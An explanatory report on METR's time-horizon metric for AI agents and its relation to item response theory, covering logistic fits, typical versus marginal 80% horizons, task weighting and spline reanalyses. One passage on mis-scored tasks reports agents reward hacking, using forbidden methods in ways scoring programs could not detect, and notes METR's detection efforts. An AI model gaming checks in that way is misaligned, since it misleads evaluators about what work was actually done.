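# Item response theory and the aggregation of AI agents' success across tasks of different difficulty

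## Time horizons and item response theory

The 50% time horizon measures what an AI agent can do in terms of human working time. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. An agent here is an AI system together with the software that lets it run commands and edit files. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in 2025 and has since used it to track progress from one release to the next.

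Item response theory is a much older body of statistics from educational testing. It uses a record of who answered which questions correctly to estimate each person's ability and each question's difficulty. METR's method is related but simpler, and several later reanalyses of METR's data restore parts of the theory that METR left out.

### The table of runs

The data form a table with one row per run, where a run is one attempt by one agent at one task, scored pass or fail. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, use such a table for 26 agents and 228 tasks. Each row lists the agent, the task, the run number, the result, and the task's human time, which is the time a skilled person needs to complete it. The fitting does not use the agent's release date, which is needed only to plot the estimated horizons over time.

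In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled the first version of METR's suite, 170 tasks from three sources. HCAST is a collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that take people from a minute to 30 hours. RE-Bench is a handful of machine learning research problems, each rated at eight hours. SWAA consists of single steps of a software developer's work that take 30 seconds or less. Identifying which of four files is a shell script, one of the easiest tasks, takes a person three seconds. Writing a script that converts data between two formats, with only example files to show the rules, takes 56 minutes. Writing custom graphics-card code that makes a trading simulator 30 times faster takes eight hours.

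The current public data come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision released in January 2026. METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which brought the total to 228, and changed the definition or the human time of another 53. The tasks fall into 79 families of similar problems, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes. An agent that can do one crossword can probably do the next, so ten tasks from one family provide less information about an agent's ability than ten unrelated tasks.

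Human times come from people whom METR paid to make timed attempts at the tasks, typically about four attempts per task. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the rest, since completion times are roughly log-normal and the geometric mean predicts agents' results better than the ordinary mean does. For 29% of the tasks there were no usable times, for example because too few people succeeded, so METR uses an expert's estimate instead. METR has measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, which are the tasks that matter most for strong agents. The people were also new to each problem, so a "two-hour task" is one that takes a competent outsider two hours. When Kwa and colleagues gave a few real issues from their own code repository to contractors, the contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers.

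Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task. Eight is still the usual figure in accounts of the data, though the number varies somewhat between agent-task pairs. Some tasks are scored on a continuous scale, and METR converts these scores into passes and failures using a threshold for each task, chosen to represent human performance.

METR has since moved on to harder tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, using much longer and more open-ended tasks. By then, the 1.1 suite had too few hard tasks left to measure the strongest models well. METR's page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a warning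 since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours on that suite are unreliable. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the 1.1 data, but the questions they raise apply to any suite built the same way.

### From passes and failures to a horizon

METR fits a curve to each agent's results: the probability of success as a function of human time. The curve is logistic, which means that it is a straight line once probabilities are rewritten as log-odds. The odds of success are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so a probability of 80% is odds of 4, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that, about 1.39. A probability of 50% has log-odds of zero. For agent $j$ and a task $i$ with human time $t_i$, the fit is

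$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = b_j\,(\log_2 h_j - \log_2 t_i).$$

There are two numbers to estimate for each agent. The first, $h_j$, is the 50% horizon. When $t_i = h_j$, the right-hand side is zero and the agent has an even chance of success. The second, $b_j$, is the slope, the amount by which the log-odds of success fall each time the human time doubles.

To find $h_j$ and $b_j$, a computer tries different pairs of values, calculates the probability of success each pair implies for every task, and keeps the pair that makes the observed success rates most likely. METR's calculation uses the agent's success rate on each task, so a task with eight runs counts no more than a task with six. METR also gives each task in a family of $n$ tasks a weight of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a family of 16 crosswords counts as much as four unrelated tasks. The square root is a compromise between counting all 16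 in full and counting the whole family as one task.

Any other horizon follows from the same line. To find the human time at which the agent succeeds with probability $q$, set the left-hand side to the log-odds of $q$ and solve for $t$:

$$t_q = h_j \cdot 2^{-\ln\left(q/(1-q)\right)/b_j}.$$

For $q = 0.5$ the exponent is zero, so the horizon is $h_j$. For $q = 0.8$ the log-odds are $\ln 4 \approx 1.386$, so the 80% horizon lies $1.386/b_j$ doublings below the 50% horizon.

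Take an agent with a 50% horizon of 240 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. The slope is a realistic one: METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives roughly 0.6 as the average on the original suite. Then $1.386/0.6 = 2.31$ doublings, a factor of $2^{2.31} \approx 4.96$, and the 80% horizon is $240/4.96$, or about 48 minutes. The whole curve for this agent looks like this:

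| Human time | Log-odds of success | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1.8 | 86% |
| 1 hour | 1.2 | 77% |
| 2 hours | 0.6 | 65% |
| 4 hours | 0 | 50% |
| 8 hours | −0.6 | 35% |
| 16 hours | −1.2 | 23% |

The agent's success rate declines slowly as tasks get longer. It still completes nearly a quarter of 16-hour tasks, and it fails one in seven half-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is five times shorter than its 50% horizon, which agrees with the four- to sixfold difference Kwa and colleagues found across the agents they tested.

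The 80% horizon depends heavily on the slope. With the same 50% horizon of 240 minutes, it would be 35 minutes at a slope of 0.5 and 61 minutes at a slope of 0.7. Horizons at higher success levels are even more sensitive. At a slope of 0.6, the 99% horizon is a little over one minute, about 1/200 of the 50% horizon. METR declines to report that figure, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the result substantially.

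There is a trap in the published formulas. Alexander Barry, in a March 2026 note for METR, gives the 80% horizon as

$$h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

This is correct when $\beta$ multiplies the natural logarithm of human time. A slope per doubling first has to be divided by $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, as Zhao does in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026). The slope of 0.6 becomes $\beta = 0.866$, and the formula returns 48 minutes as before. Using 0.6 directly gives 24 minutes, half the right answer. The mistake is easy to make because METR's 2025 post on domains also uses $\beta$ for a slope per doubling. It equates a value of 0.25 with odds that change by a factor of 1.28, which is $e^{0.25}$, when the task length doubles.

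METR estimates uncertainty with a three-level bootstrap that resamples task families, then tasks within families, then runs within tasks, and refits the curve each time. The intervals are wide. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, has a 50% horizon of 320 minutes on the 1.1 suite, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. Most of that width comes from the choice of tasks, so a horizon depends on the suite as well as the agent. Between the first suite and the second, GPT-5's estimate rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6, though neither agent had changed. METR moved to new testing software at the same time, but attributes most of the shift to the tasks and to noise in the runs.

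### Ability and difficulty in an exam

Suppose a school sets two mathematics exams of twenty questions each. Ana takes the first and gets fifteen right, while Ben takes the second and gets ten right. If the second exam is harder, Ben may be the better mathematician, so their raw scores are not enough to compare them. If five questions appear on both exams, the results on those five show how the two groups of pupils compare, and the results on the remaining questions then show how the exams compare in difficulty. Item response theory estimates every pupil's ability and every question's difficulty at the same time.

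The simplest version is the one-parameter or Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. Each pupil $j$ has an ability $\theta_j$, each question $i$ has a difficulty $d_i$, and the log-odds of a correct answer are the difference:

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \theta_j - d_i.$$

A pupil whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. The chance rises to 73% if the pupil's ability is one unit above the difficulty, and to 88% if it is two units above. Researchers can't observe abilities or difficulties directly, so they estimate them by finding the values that make the recorded answers most likely.

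The Rasch model treats all questions as equally good at telling pupils apart, which real questions are not. A badly worded question may trip up strong and weak pupils almost alike. The two-parameter model gives each question a discrimination $a_i$ as well:

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_i\,(\theta_j - d_i).$$

With $a_i = 2$, a pupil one unit above the question's difficulty succeeds 88% of the time, and a pupil one unit below it succeeds 12% of the time. With $a_i = 0.5$, the same two pupils succeed 62% and 38% of the time. With $a_i = 0$, the chance of success doesn't depend on ability, so the answer gives no information about a pupil's ability.

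The scale for ability and difficulty has no natural zero. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty does not change the differences between them or the predicted probabilities, so exam data could not be used to choose between the two versions. The two-parameter model has no natural unit either, because doubling all the abilities and difficulties and halving all the discriminations also leaves the predictions unchanged. (The Rasch equation above seems to have a unit only because it fixes the multiplier at one. If it instead used an adjustable multiplier common to all questions, the unit would be arbitrary again.) *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026), which applies the two-parameter model to AI benchmarks, therefore centres its scale at zero by convention. As with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, one can rank agents on such a scale and compare the gaps between them, but it is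 meaningless to say that one agent is twice as able as another.

Human time can give the difficulty scale the zero and unit it lacks. If a task's difficulty is the base-2 logarithm of its human time in minutes, a one-minute task has difficulty zero, and each additional unit doubles the time. METR uses human time from the start, while Liu and colleagues introduce it only at the end. They estimate difficulties from agents' successes and failures alone, then fit a line between those difficulties and the logarithm of human time. They find that one unit of difficulty corresponds to a factor of about 2.26 in time.

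### METR's fit as a special case

Kwa and colleagues explain in an appendix how METR's equation relates to the two-parameter model. METR's equation replaces each task's estimated difficulty $d_i$ with $\log_2 t_i$, which is already in the table. The agent's ability $\theta_j$ is then on the same scale, so it can be written as $\log_2 h_j$, where $h_j$ is a length of time. The slope also varies by agent instead of by task, so $a_i$ becomes $b_j$.

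The last step makes "special case" only loosely true. Fixing the difficulties restricts the ordinary two-parameter model, but moving the slope from tasks to agents replaces one kind of flexibility with another, since that model has no slopes for agents. The term is exact if all agents share one slope, as in a version that Barry also fitted for METR. That version is a Rasch model with a common multiplier and with every difficulty fixed at the logarithm of human time.

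The two slopes also mean different things. A task's discrimination describes how sharply the task separates strong agents from weak ones, while an agent's slope describes how sharply its success falls off as tasks get longer. METR's fit has no parameter to show that a particular task is a poor test, perhaps because its instructions are ambiguous. And with a slope for each agent, two success curves can cross. For example, if one agent has a 50% horizon of 240 minutes and a slope of 0.4, and another has a 50% horizon of 180 minutes and a slope of 0.8, the first agent's 80% horizon is only 22 minutes, against 54 for the second. Which agent is better then depends on the success rate one cares about. In the Rasch model the curves cannot cross, because an abler agent is more likely to succeed at every task.

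Kwa and colleagues had practical reasons for the simplification. Each agent's horizon depends only on its own results, whereas in item response theory a new agent's runs can shift the estimated difficulties and therefore the other agents' estimated abilities. The horizon is already expressed in minutes, so it needs no conversion. The simplified model also has far fewer parameters. For 26 agents and 228 tasks, METR estimates 52 numbers, while the full two-parameter model has 26 abilities, 228 difficulties and 228 discriminations. The simplification was a sensible choice in early 2025, when there were only 16 agents to learn from. However, they gave up tools that test designers use to decide which questions are worth asking, and they had to assume that the time a task takes humans determines how hard it is for an agent, which standard item response theory does not.

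### Equal lengths, unequal tasks

A task's human time doesn't determine how difficult it is for agents. Kwa and colleagues themselves note that tasks with the same human time vary widely in difficulty for agents. Among the hardest for their length were two kinds of task in which the agent has to guess a hidden function and is penalized for each probe of it. Agents at the time did badly when feedback wasn't easy to get, and human time doesn't measure how easy it is to get.

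On its page of estimates, METR puts GPT-5's 50% horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. All runs at a task therefore had the same result for about two thirds of these tasks. If every run had a 50% chance of success, six runs at a task would all have the same result only 3% of the time.

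Nguyen and Fithian ran the same check across the whole table. Using success probabilities from a METR-style fit and assuming that runs were independent, they calculated the share of agent-task pairs in which every run should have the same result. The expected share was about 60%, which is high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given agent. The actual share was 83%.

Unequal difficulty accounts for some of this excess. If one two-hour task is easy and another is hard, most runs at the easy one will pass and most runs at the hard one will fail, even if runs at the same task are independent. But item response theory gives each task a single difficulty for all agents, and an agent can have its own reasons for passing or failing a particular task every time. It may know the software library involved, or misread the instructions the same way on each attempt. Nguyen and Fithian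 therefore allow an agent's runs at the same task to be correlated even after accounting for the task's difficulty.

METR's success curves can still be right as averages. Nguyen and Fithian call the independence assumption "certainly wrong" but add that the curves may be sound all the same. However, very different agents can have the same curve. One agent might pass any four-hour task half the time, while another always passes half of the four-hour tasks and never passes the others. Both would have a 50% horizon of four hours. If each made six attempts at one randomly drawn four-hour task, the first would succeed at least once 98% of the time and the second 50%. A horizon has to refer either to a task of average difficulty or to a task drawn at random, and the two are equivalent for the first agent but not for the second. An analyst would also learn something new from a second run at the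 same task by the first agent, but nothing from a second run by the other.

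## Choosing between a typical task and a random task

In this report, a typical horizon is the horizon for a task of average difficulty, and a marginal horizon is the horizon for a task drawn at random. The two are usually the same at a 50% success rate, but at 80% the marginal horizon can be several times shorter. In February 2026, this difference started a dispute over whether METR's published 80% horizons were ten times too long.

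### The two definitions

A hard one-hour task may be as difficult for agents as an ordinary four-hour task. Its difficulty is then two doublings above the average for its length. Write $\varepsilon_i$ for this excess difficulty, so that an average task has $\varepsilon_i = 0$ and an unusually easy one has a negative value. The residual spread $s$ is the standard deviation of $\varepsilon_i$ among tasks with the same human time. The log-odds of success at task $i$ become

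$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = b_j\,(\log_2 h_j - \log_2 t_i - \varepsilon_i).$$

Here $b_j$ is the slope within a task, the fall in log-odds each time difficulty doubles. It is steeper than the slope of METR's curves, which mix tasks of different difficulty.

The typical horizon ignores the spread. Set $\varepsilon_i = 0$ and find the human time at which the probability of success equals $q$. For the marginal horizon, first average the probability over all the tasks of a given length. If the excess difficulties follow a normal distribution with density $\phi_s$, the average is

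$$\bar p_j(t) = \int \frac{1}{1+e^{-b_j(\log_2 h_j-\log_2 t-\varepsilon)}}\;\phi_s(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon,$$

and the marginal horizon is the human time at which $\bar p_j(t) = q$. Nguyen and Fithian define the time horizon in this second way, as a property of an agent and a distribution of tasks, and evaluate an integral of this form to find it.

Someone who gives an agent a task and knows only the task's length needs the marginal horizon. The typical horizon suits someone who also knows that the task is of ordinary difficulty for its length.

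### Why the spread shortens the 80% horizon

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 240 minutes and a slope of 1 within a task. For a task of average difficulty, its 80% horizon is 1.386 doublings shorter, or $240/2^{1.386} \approx 92$ minutes.

Suppose that half of all 92-minute tasks are two doublings harder than average and the other half are two doublings easier. The agent's log-odds of success are $1.39 - 2 = -0.61$ on the hard tasks and $1.39 + 2 = 3.39$ on the easy ones, so it succeeds 35% and 97% of the time, respectively. The average is 66%, well below the 80% for a task of average difficulty, because the success rate can rise at most 20 percentage points above 80% but can fall much further below it.

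With a normal spread, the integral gives these results:

| Residual spread | Typical 80% horizon | Marginal 80% horizon | Success at a random 92-minute task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 minutes | 92 minutes | 80% |
| 2 doublings | 92 minutes | 51 minutes | 70% |
| 4 doublings | 92 minutes | 19 minutes | 62% |

An agent with an 80% success rate on random tasks can also do much better on some tasks than on others of the same length. With a spread of 2 doublings, the agent succeeds 90% of the time at a 51-minute task of average difficulty. But about 13% of 51-minute tasks are so hard that it fails them more than half the time.

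There is a shortcut that avoids the integral. A logistic curve has nearly the same shape as the cumulative curve of a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sqrt{8/\pi}$, about 1.6. Averaging over a normal spread adds the two variances, which stretches the curve sideways. The result is close to another logistic curve with the same 50% point and a gentler slope:

$$\bar b_j = \frac{b_j}{\sqrt{1+\pi b_j^2 s^2/8}}.$$

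For a slope of 1 within a task, the shortcut gives a slope of 0.62 across tasks with a spread of 2 doublings and 0.37 with a spread of 4. The corresponding 80% horizons are 51 and 18 minutes, so the shortcut is only slightly off even for the wider spread.

A slope of 0.62 is close to the average of roughly 0.6 that METR found on its original suite. An agent with a slope of 1 within a task and a residual spread of 2 doublings would produce almost the same success curve as an agent with a slope of 0.6 and no spread, so success rates by length can't distinguish between the two.

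At 240 minutes, the agent succeeds 12% of the time at a task two doublings harder than average and 88% of the time at one two doublings easier, which averages to 50%. Because the logistic curve is symmetric around its midpoint, the average stays at 50% for any spread of difficulty that is symmetric around the mean, and the typical and marginal 50% horizons are then equal. The difficulties in real task suites may not be spread symmetrically.

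### Impossible and mis-scored tasks

Suppose that 20% of the tasks at every length are impossible, perhaps because the instructions refer to a file that doesn't exist, and that the others all have average difficulty for their length. To succeed half the time overall, the agent must succeed in $0.5/0.8 = 62.5\%$ of its runs on the possible tasks. That requires log-odds of 0.51, so the 50% horizon falls from 240 minutes to $240/2^{0.51}$, or about 168 minutes. If the possible tasks also have a residual spread of 2 doublings, it falls to about 134 minutes.

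The agent has no 80% horizon for a random task in this case. It fails every impossible task and occasionally fails a possible one, so its overall success rate stays below 80% however short the tasks are. The typical horizon is defined only if "average difficulty" refers to the possible tasks, and it is then still 240 minutes at 50% and 92 minutes at 80%.

A few impossible tasks lower the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. If 5% of the tasks are impossible and there is no other spread, the 50% horizon falls by 7%, to 223 minutes, while the 80% horizon falls by 18%, to 75 minutes. Thomas Kwa's *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, which METR (2026) published in January, points out that some work isn't worth automating unless an agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. But if 2% of a suite's tasks are broken, no agent has a 99% horizon on it.

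Scoring errors can also lengthen horizons. If the scoring program passes 20% of tasks whatever the agent submits, the 50% horizon in the example rises from 240 minutes to 342, and the 80% horizon from 92 to 112.

To rule out impossible tasks, Kwa and colleagues made sure that someone had completed each task in the original suite. Many of these people were METR staff, whose attempts METR did not use for the human times. A task that passes this check can still mislead an agent.

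In one of their experiments, for example, the task was to find a fact in a folder of research papers. The instructions called the relevant paper "the AR report", but its name was "ARA report". OpenAI's o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing and guessed, and it succeeded in 34% of its runs. The researchers then gave the files and folders meaningless names and removed the paper's name from the instructions, to see whether a messier task would be harder. People took 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose to 50%, apparently because it now searched more widely.

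Other flaws favour the agent. Some of the shortest tasks are multiple-choice questions that an agent has a 25% chance of guessing correctly, although Kwa and colleagues found that this affected only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3. In one machine learning task, agents sometimes used forbidden methods in an indirect way that the scoring program could not detect. When METR revised the suite in January 2026, it said that most of the tasks it changed or removed had a confusing description, a scoring error, or an easy way to reward hack, which means getting a passing score without doing the intended work. METR now looks for reward hacking with keyword searches and AI reviewers as well as by hand, and several people examine suspicious runs before deciding whether to change the score.

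Even a pass achieved without cheating may be of little use to a user. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real software issues. According to METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the recent agents' solutions that passed its automatic tests. The maintainers apply a stricter standard than the tests, and the result comes from a different set of tasks. But if half of an agent's passes were disallowed at every task length, its success rate could never exceed 50%, and it would have no 50% horizon.

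### Moss's tenfold gap

Jonas Moss (2026) started the argument about METR's 80% horizons with *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis of METR's public data. Most of the post is about forecasts, but it also compares typical and marginal horizons.

Moss fitted a Bayesian version of the two-parameter model from item response theory. A Bayesian analysis starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown quantity and uses the data to narrow it. Moss assumed that a task's difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its human time, plus a random amount for each task. The estimated spread of these random amounts was large, with one standard deviation equivalent to multiplying the human time by about 4.7, or 2.2 doublings.

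From this model Moss calculated both kinds of 80% horizon. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are those that Kwa read off Moss's chart.

| Agent | METR's 80% horizon | Moss's typical horizon | Moss's marginal horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | about 15 minutes | 21.1 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42 minutes | about 110 minutes | 5 minutes |

METR's equation has no term for differences among tasks of the same length, so Moss inferred that METR's horizons must describe a task of typical difficulty. If so, the published 80% horizons would be roughly ten times too long for users, who care about random tasks. Moss admitted that a corrected 80% horizon of about six minutes for the strongest agents sounded short, but found it believable because agents rarely get the context and the subtler intentions right on the first try. Moss treated the recorded human times as exact,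 and expected the gap to shrink in an analysis that allowed for errors in them.

### The replies from METR

Kwa replied that METR's method comes closer to the marginal horizon. METR fits its curve to every run on every task, so the results near one hour include both easy and hard one-hour tasks. METR could not have calculated a typical horizon, because it never estimates the average difficulty of tasks of a given length. Alex Barry, the statistician who wrote METR's March 2026 note on its formulas, agreed. Models that give each task its own difficulty need a separate step to average over those difficulties. METR's model does not include them, so the variation in difficulty among tasks of the same length flattens its curve instead.

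Moss conceded that it was wrong to say METR's original approach measured the typical horizon, but did not see how it could measure the marginal horizon without integrating over task difficulties. Moss suggested that METR's figure might be neither.

Kwa and Barry have the stronger argument here. In the earlier example with two kinds of 92-minute task, the agent passes 35% of its runs on the hard ones and 97% on the easy ones. A table with equal numbers of each shows a 66% success rate at 92 minutes. METR's model is fitted to that 66%, which already averages over the two kinds, so it cannot recover the 80% that the agent would achieve on a task of average difficulty.

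Moss's doubt is still partly justified, because the average of many logistic curves isn't exactly logistic. METR's curve has only two parameters, so failures on very short tasks can lower the fitted success rate at other lengths. A normal spread alone distorts the fit only slightly, as the difference between 18 and 19 minutes in the example suggests. Impossible tasks distort it more, because METR's curve always approaches 100% for very short tasks, while the observed success rate stays below 100% if some of those tasks are impossible.

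The concession settled what METR's method is meant to estimate, but not how long the marginal horizon is. Kwa expected it to be longer than METR's figure, because errors in the human times flatten METR's curve. Removing their effect would steepen the curve and lengthen the 80% horizon. Also removing the effect of real differences in difficulty would lengthen it further, to the typical horizon. On this view, METR's estimate of 42 minutes for Opus 4.5 is too short, whereas Moss's estimate of 5 minutes implies that METR's is about eight times too long.

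Barry had independently built a Bayesian model that also averaged over tasks. For recent leading agents, it gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. (Barry first wrote "half as long", then corrected this after Moss questioned it.) This is weak evidence, because Barry attributed part of the increase to the choice of data, and most of the differences were within the margins of uncertainty. A month later, in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026), Barry still listed Bayesian models among the approaches not yet explored thoroughly enough to present. Several simpler alternatives in that note also gave longer 80% horizons than METR's standard curve.

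Barry attributed the disagreement to Moss's use of a single residual spread for all tasks, including those whose human times are only experts' estimates. Errors in those estimates then look like real differences in difficulty. Barry handled the two groups separately and calculated horizons only for tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. To some extent they were answering different questions, because Moss's random task might be one whose length was only estimated.

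This cannot be the whole explanation, because even Moss's own spread is too small to produce the gap between the typical and marginal horizons in Moss's analysis. If excess difficulty is normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, 80% of tasks are less than $0.84s$ above the mean. The marginal 80% horizon can then be at most $0.84s$ doublings shorter than the typical one, however steep the slope within a task. A spread of 2.2 doublings limits the difference to 1.9 doublings, a factor of about 3.7, but Moss's two horizons differ by a factor of 22 for Opus 4.5 and 26 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

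For Opus 4.5, a typical horizon of 110 minutes and a spread of 2.2 doublings imply a marginal horizon of at least 30 minutes. Combining these figures with METR's 50% horizon of 320 minutes gives a slope within a task of 0.9 and a marginal 80% horizon of just under an hour. That is a little longer than METR's 42 minutes, as Kwa expected, and more than ten times Moss's 5 minutes.

The extra gap may come from the discriminations, which Moss estimated separately for each task. On a task with very low discrimination, even an agent whose ability is far above the task's difficulty succeeds only a little more than half the time. A few such tasks could lower the average success rate at every length and make the marginal 80% horizon much shorter. Barry noted that such a model must average over discriminations as well as difficulties. But Moss attributed the gap to differences in difficulty, and Kwa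 could not say why the marginal figure was so low.

An analyst can check Moss's figure more simply, without item response theory, by averaging Opus 4.5's success rates in METR's public table over the tasks that take people 10 to 30 minutes. If the agent's marginal 80% horizon is really 5 minutes, it should fail more than a fifth of its runs at those tasks. Until someone reconciles Moss's figure with that average, the claim of a tenfold overstatement is not a good reason to discard METR's 80% horizons.

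### What a random task is drawn from

Moss, Kwa and Barry agree that the marginal horizon is the one to report. However, that horizon depends on the pool of tasks being sampled. A random one-hour task from a software company's backlog differs from one drawn from METR's suite.

People designed METR's tasks one by one, for variety and ease of automatic scoring, rather than drawing them at random from a larger collection. After the January 2026 revision, METR wrote that the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and that the revision had shown how important it is to define the distribution one wants to measure. The suite also has very few tasks of some lengths. *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 post by the pseudonymous shash42, counts just 14 one-to-four-hour tasks in the original suite, although the best agents of 2025 had horizons in that range.

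For a fixed set of tasks, the weights determine what "a random task" means. Nguyen and Fithian compare three choices of weights. Suppose a suite's two-hour tasks are a family of 16 similar puzzles, which an agent completes 90% of the time, and four unrelated tasks, which it completes 30% of the time.

| Weighting | Weight of a task in a family of $n$ | How the random task is drawn | Average success in the example |
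|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-task | $1$ | Pick any task | 78% |
| Square-root-family | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | Pick a family with probability proportional to $\sqrt{n}$, then a task from it | 60% |
| Equal-family | $1/n$ | Pick any family, then a task from it | 42% |

The agent's 50% horizon would be longer than two hours under the first two weightings and shorter than two hours under the third, even though the results of its runs would be the same.

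Equal-task weighting makes sense if the sizes of the families reflect how often each kind of work comes up. In METR's suite, they more likely reflect how easy it was to write another variant. Equal-family weighting avoids this problem, but it gives a single odd task as much influence as 16 puzzles, and it depends on where the designers drew the boundaries between families. It is hard to think of a real stream of work that METR's square-root weighting describes.

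METR uses the weights more to account for overlap between similar tasks than to choose a population. Nguyen and Fithian account for it more directly in one of their models, by giving the tasks in each family a shared deviation in difficulty. They then calculate horizons for a new task from a new family, which is a clear definition of "random" and a sensible one for predicting how an agent will do on unfamiliar work.

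The appropriate weights depend on the task suite. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies METR's method to Project Euler, a well-known collection of mathematical programming problems, and leaves out the family weights because the problems are not grouped into families.

The choice of weights matters much less on METR's suite than in the invented example. Barry found that removing the square-root weights changed the horizons by less than 10%. Kwa and colleagues found much the same trend over time with equal-task and equal-family weights on the original suite.

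Removing tasks can have a much larger effect. METR has published 34 of the 228 tasks in the current suite, including all five from RE-Bench. When Barry left out these 34, most agents' 50% horizons changed by only 5 to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Training on the public tasks could produce such a drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and in simple checks METR found no sign that the agent had memorised the RE-Bench tasks.

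The high scores on RE-Bench seem to reflect real skill at a particular kind of work, improving machine learning code against a measurable target. On one of these tasks, training a small chatbot, Opus 4.5 failed every run and Opus 4.6 passed every run. In its note, METR therefore treats the selection of tasks as the largest source of uncertainty in the horizons, larger than the choice of statistical model. An analyst who wants to know how Opus 4.6 would do at other kinds of eight-hour work has good reason to prefer the shorter horizon.

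## Estimating difficulty from human time

METR's curve rests on the assumption that a task's difficulty for agents rises by the same amount each time its human time doubles. Item response theory can test this assumption because it can estimate difficulty from agents' passes and failures alone. Two groups tested it in 2026 and reached different conclusions. In *BRIDGE*, Liu and colleagues found a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, and used it to predict human times on other benchmarks. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty hardly rises as human time increases from 2 to 30 minutes.

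### From outcomes to a time

Nguyen and Fithian call the general method capability anchoring. An analyst starts by estimating every agent's ability and every task's difficulty from the table of runs, as in the exam example. The analyst then regresses the difficulties on the logarithms of the human times, which gives a conversion function $f$, the average difficulty of tasks of each length. The last step reads each agent's ability back as a time. An agent's 50% horizon is the human time at which the average difficulty equals its ability:

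$$\log_2 h_j = f^{-1}(\theta_j).$$

Suppose average difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of task time, from −1 for four-minute tasks to +1 for 64-minute tasks. Each doubling of task time then adds 0.5 to the average difficulty, so an agent with an ability of 0 has a 50% horizon of 16 minutes, and an agent with an ability of 0.5 has a 50% horizon of 32 minutes.

An analyst can also stop after the first step. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks into a score in arbitrary units. It can therefore include benchmarks without human times, but its scores cannot be read as hours. Epoch changed GPT-5's score from 2.7 to 150 solely by changing the scale, as Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*.

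METR's method does all three steps at once by assuming in advance that $f$ is a straight line. This leaves much less to estimate, but the fit can't show if the line is wrong over some range of task lengths.

### A baseline and two alternatives

Nguyen and Fithian compared three ways of getting from human time to difficulty, using the 228 tasks and 26 agents in METR's public data. All three start from a Rasch model with a common multiplier:

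$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = b\,(\theta_j - d_i).$$

The main difference between them is what they put in for the difficulty $d_i$.

| Version | Difficulty of task $i$ |
|---|---|
| Baseline | $\log_2 t_i$ |
| Model 1 | $f(\log_2 t_i)$ |
| Model 2 | $f(\log_2 t_i) + u_{F(i)} + \varepsilon_i$ |

The baseline is METR's curve with one slope for all agents. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Barry pulled each agent's slope towards the average and found that stronger pulls gave better predictions for tasks left out of the fit. Barry therefore gave every agent the same slope. Nguyen and Fithian found that this version beat METR's usual one on 11 of their 12 measures, so it is the stronger baseline.

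Model 1 replaces the straight line with a monotone spline, a smooth curve that can flatten but never fall. Its cubic pieces meet at four points between the shortest and longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian fix both ends of the curve at their baseline values, so that one unit of difficulty still corresponds to one doubling on average across the suite.

METR had already suggested in January 2026 that some kind of spline would be better than its two-parameter curve, and Barry tried one in March without beating the shared-slope version. Nguyen and Fithian think this was because Barry fitted a separate spline to each agent. One agent's results provide little information about the shape of the whole curve, since the agent passes nearly everything far below its horizon and fails nearly everything far above it. Model 1 gets its evidence about short tasks from weak agents and about long tasks from strong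 ones.

Model 2 adds the variation among tasks of the same length. The term $u_{F(i)}$ is the deviation shared by a task family, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the deviation of the single task. Both follow normal distributions whose widths can change with human time. For a new task from a new family, the residual spread combines the two:

$$s(t)^2 = \tau(t)^2 + \sigma(t)^2,$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the family term and $\sigma$ that of the task term. With the family term in place, Model 2 does not need METR's square-root weights. It is also the version that allows for correlated runs.

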